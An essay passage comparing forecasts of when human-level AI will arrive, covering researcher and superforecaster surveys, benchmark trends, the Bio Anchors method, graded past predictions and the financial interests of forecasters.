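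Before the METR report, Google DeepMind's co-founders gave somewhat later dates. Shane Legg wrote at the end of 2011 that human-level AI would most likely arrive in the 2020s, with 2028 as the average of his forecast, and he has kept roughly to that date. He based the forecast on the steady growth of computing power and data. More recently he has given a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can. Demis Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). That article misstates the result of the 2023 researcher survey, but its figure for Hassabis matches what he has said elsewhere. He sets a more demanding standard for AGI than Legg does, and thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary.

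### Reasons to expect a longer wait

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks models already have enough raw intelligence for most of these jobs but get confused and make things up, and that these faults are shrinking at about the rate METR's time horizons suggest. AGI could come sooner if AI improves itself, or later if computing power runs short around 2028 or if AI needs a kind of continual learning that written notes can't provide.

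Alexander distinguishes this date from when AI will do the work. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them, because companies are slow to adopt new technology and regulators may block its use. On his estimates, AGI could arrive in 2034 and people could still hold most knowledge-work jobs in 2044.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% to something similar before 2028. At the low end of that range, its disagreement with Erdil is 15 percentage points and one year, which is much smaller than the difference between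 2027 and 2040 suggests.

Yann LeCun has argued for years that predicting text can't lead to human-level intelligence, because a language model doesn't learn how the physical world behaves well enough to plan in it. He expects progress to come from systems that learn from video and predict what will happen next in more abstract terms. If he is right, better scores on text-based work are weak evidence of how close AI is to human level. But language models keep doing things his view seemed to rule out, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game from the screen. LeCun can reply that success in a game played on a grid of coloured squares doesn't show that a model can plan in the physical world.

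Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks will stay unreliable unless developers combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. The video-game task now looks much easier than it did when they made the bet. The bet is useful because Marcus specified what would prove him wrong, which few critics or enthusiasts do.

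### Some say it is already here

In a February 2026 comment article in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They point out that no person is good at everything, and that people credit others with general intelligence based on what those others can do in conversation and at work. They think the leading language models qualify by the same standard. Objections such as the models' lack of bodies or inefficient learning fail, in their view, because these don't show that a system lacks the abilities it displays.

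The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection from AI but not from people. It doesn't show an employer that AI can take over a whole job. Chen and colleagues could agree with a LEAP panellist about every test result and still give a date decades earlier, because LEAP requires AI to beat most professionals at nearly all their tasks. Chollet, who defines intelligence by learning efficiency, would not accept Chen and colleagues' standard either.

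Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 22.3% said, like Chen, that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers give very different answers even when they read the same definition.

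### Does AI need new ideas?

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported in March 2025 that 76% of the AI researchers it surveyed thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People still cite this figure, but it is out of date. It predates the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 and proved the Riemann hypothesis, and developers have changed their methods since. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises a more recent expert report, which finds that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, and that developers are shifting towards reasoning and towards using more computing power while a model works on a problem. This shift could support either sceptics or optimists about scaling, depending on whether it counts as a new idea or as more scaling.

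In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought it already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views. The need for a breakthrough is therefore a weaker reason to expect AGI late than it appears, since tens of thousands of researchers are looking for one with help from AI.

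### How much do benchmarks count?

People who expect AI to get the same test scores next year can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who treats benchmarks related to AI research as a fairly good guide to when AI will automate that research, and Erdil, who thinks they are much less informative. Epoch AI also quotes Patel's observation that models get more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict.

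Evidence from real work partly supports both sides. The figures that Naam took from OpenAI and Google favour Erdil's view. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers, instead of using automatic marking, to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

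If that trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. However, Mertens and colleagues count work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient. LEAP's definition requires better work than nine in ten professionals produce, so AI could meet this forecast and still fall well short of that definition. The forecast also doesn't cover meetings, phone calls or anything else that isn't text.

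### Bottlenecks outside the software

Many people who expect AI to automate its own research disagree about what would follow. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of projects, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. They differed widely on when this would happen and how quickly.

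In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, when forecasters were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They still thought such a speed-up unlikely because experiments would take time. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic is already that fast, so 8% now looks low, although one company's results don't settle the question.

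Bottlenecks matter more when the milestone involves the whole economy. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. A laboratory can replace its software overnight, but a hospital or a building firm has to change its equipment, contracts and staff. This is a good reason to expect a delay between capable AI and a transformed economy, though it gives little reason to doubt that AI will soon be capable.

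Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things people may mean by a "timeline", including the arrival of a system with a given ability, effects in the physical world, and the point where humans can no longer change course. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and of full automation in 2040 could both be right. They would conflict only if such a researcher led quickly to full automation, and the speed of that step depends largely on robots, factories and laws.

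### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, except those that named a date now past. But people also forecast test scores, revenue and scientific milestones. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders were a little too fast. Epoch AI analysed predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year. These are results from both:

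| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | The 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | The 421 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | The 421 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
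| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, VentureBeat reported. By December 2024 the median date had moved slightly later, to about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given such a proof a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He now thinks he was wrong to assume a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the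 few who predicted the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two technical reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low benchmark scores grow. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may double again to 8%, rather than rise to 6%. Forecasts that add two points each time will be far too low until the score approaches its maximum.

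Yet Epoch AI's results show that not everyone underestimated AI's progress on the benchmarks. The 421 forecasters, whom the organisers recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They did much worse outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, compared with the 2% they expected. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

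Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Those who gave later dates were slightly better at predicting test scores, though the difference could be due to chance. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore give little reason to prefer anyone's date for AGI. Forecasters can answer the short-term questions by extending a trend, but their long-term disagreement is mostly about where that trend leads.

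### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Among the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would be writing 90% of code, and Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its results aren't a fair measure of forecasters in general.

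Some of these predictions were premature rather than completely wrong. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. That rule doesn't account for Hinton's claim in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

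*AI 2027* has been surprisingly accurate so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and that it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But the early part of the scenario mostly extended existing trends, and its most extreme events are set later.

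Expected dates don't always move in the same direction. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Many respondents had expected AI to master narrow tasks, such as certain games, sooner than it did. The Metaculus date for AGI also moved about two years later in the year to February 2026, after a long period of moving steadily earlier.

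### A long-range forecast that missed

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, was one of the most careful attempts to predict AGI from computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and other biological yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. She then worked out when developers would have that much, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. The forecast was right that larger computers would drive rapid progress, but its dates centred on the 2050s, which now seems much too late.

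A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good method can miss by decades. GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, needed about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Suppose human-level AI needs the equivalent of $10^{33}$, ten billion times as much. If the effective amount of computing doubles every year, developers will reach that amount in 33 years, in 2053. If it quadruples every year, they will reach it in 17 years, in 2037. Both growth rates could have seemed reasonable in 2020. The requirement of $10^{33}$ is even less certain, because nobody has trained a human-level AI and measured how much computing it took.

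Legg's date of 2028 has held up far better, but it is one of many old forecasts, and people remember the ones that still look plausible. Good also understood computers well, and he predicted an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Vague forecasts can't be scrutinized in this way. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, he could mark this one right based on models that already exist.

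### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey replied. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, so a low response rate need not bias the result much. The choice of whom to invite may matter more. AI Impacts invites people who publish in academic venues, where the leading companies publish less than they used to, according to Portfolio. The survey therefore probably misses many of the people who have seen unreleased models. Including them might make the forecast dates earlier, though they may have expected AGI soon even before they joined those companies.

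80,000 Hours compares two groups of skilled forecasters who used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a team called Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT launched between the two forecasts, which may explain some of the difference. But Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time on AI. That could mean they knew more, or that people who think AI is important choose to study it. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these explanations is right.

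The forecasters who moved to 2027 are not independent of each other either. Mother Jones notes that their circle is small and that Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married. Many of them read the same METR report, with the same evidence missing, and then read each other's reactions to it. If ten people change their minds because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

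Financial interests could bias forecasts in both directions. Company leaders are best placed to know what is coming, but they also need investors to believe it will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Benaich invests in AI companies. LeCun founded a company to build an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are reaching their limits.

Some forecasters have taken positions that don't obviously serve their interests. Erdil's company sells training environments to AI developers and would presumably benefit from more excitement about automation, yet he expects full automation later than most people in the industry do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. This is good evidence that both men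 are sincere, but they can't both be right about how soon full automation will come.
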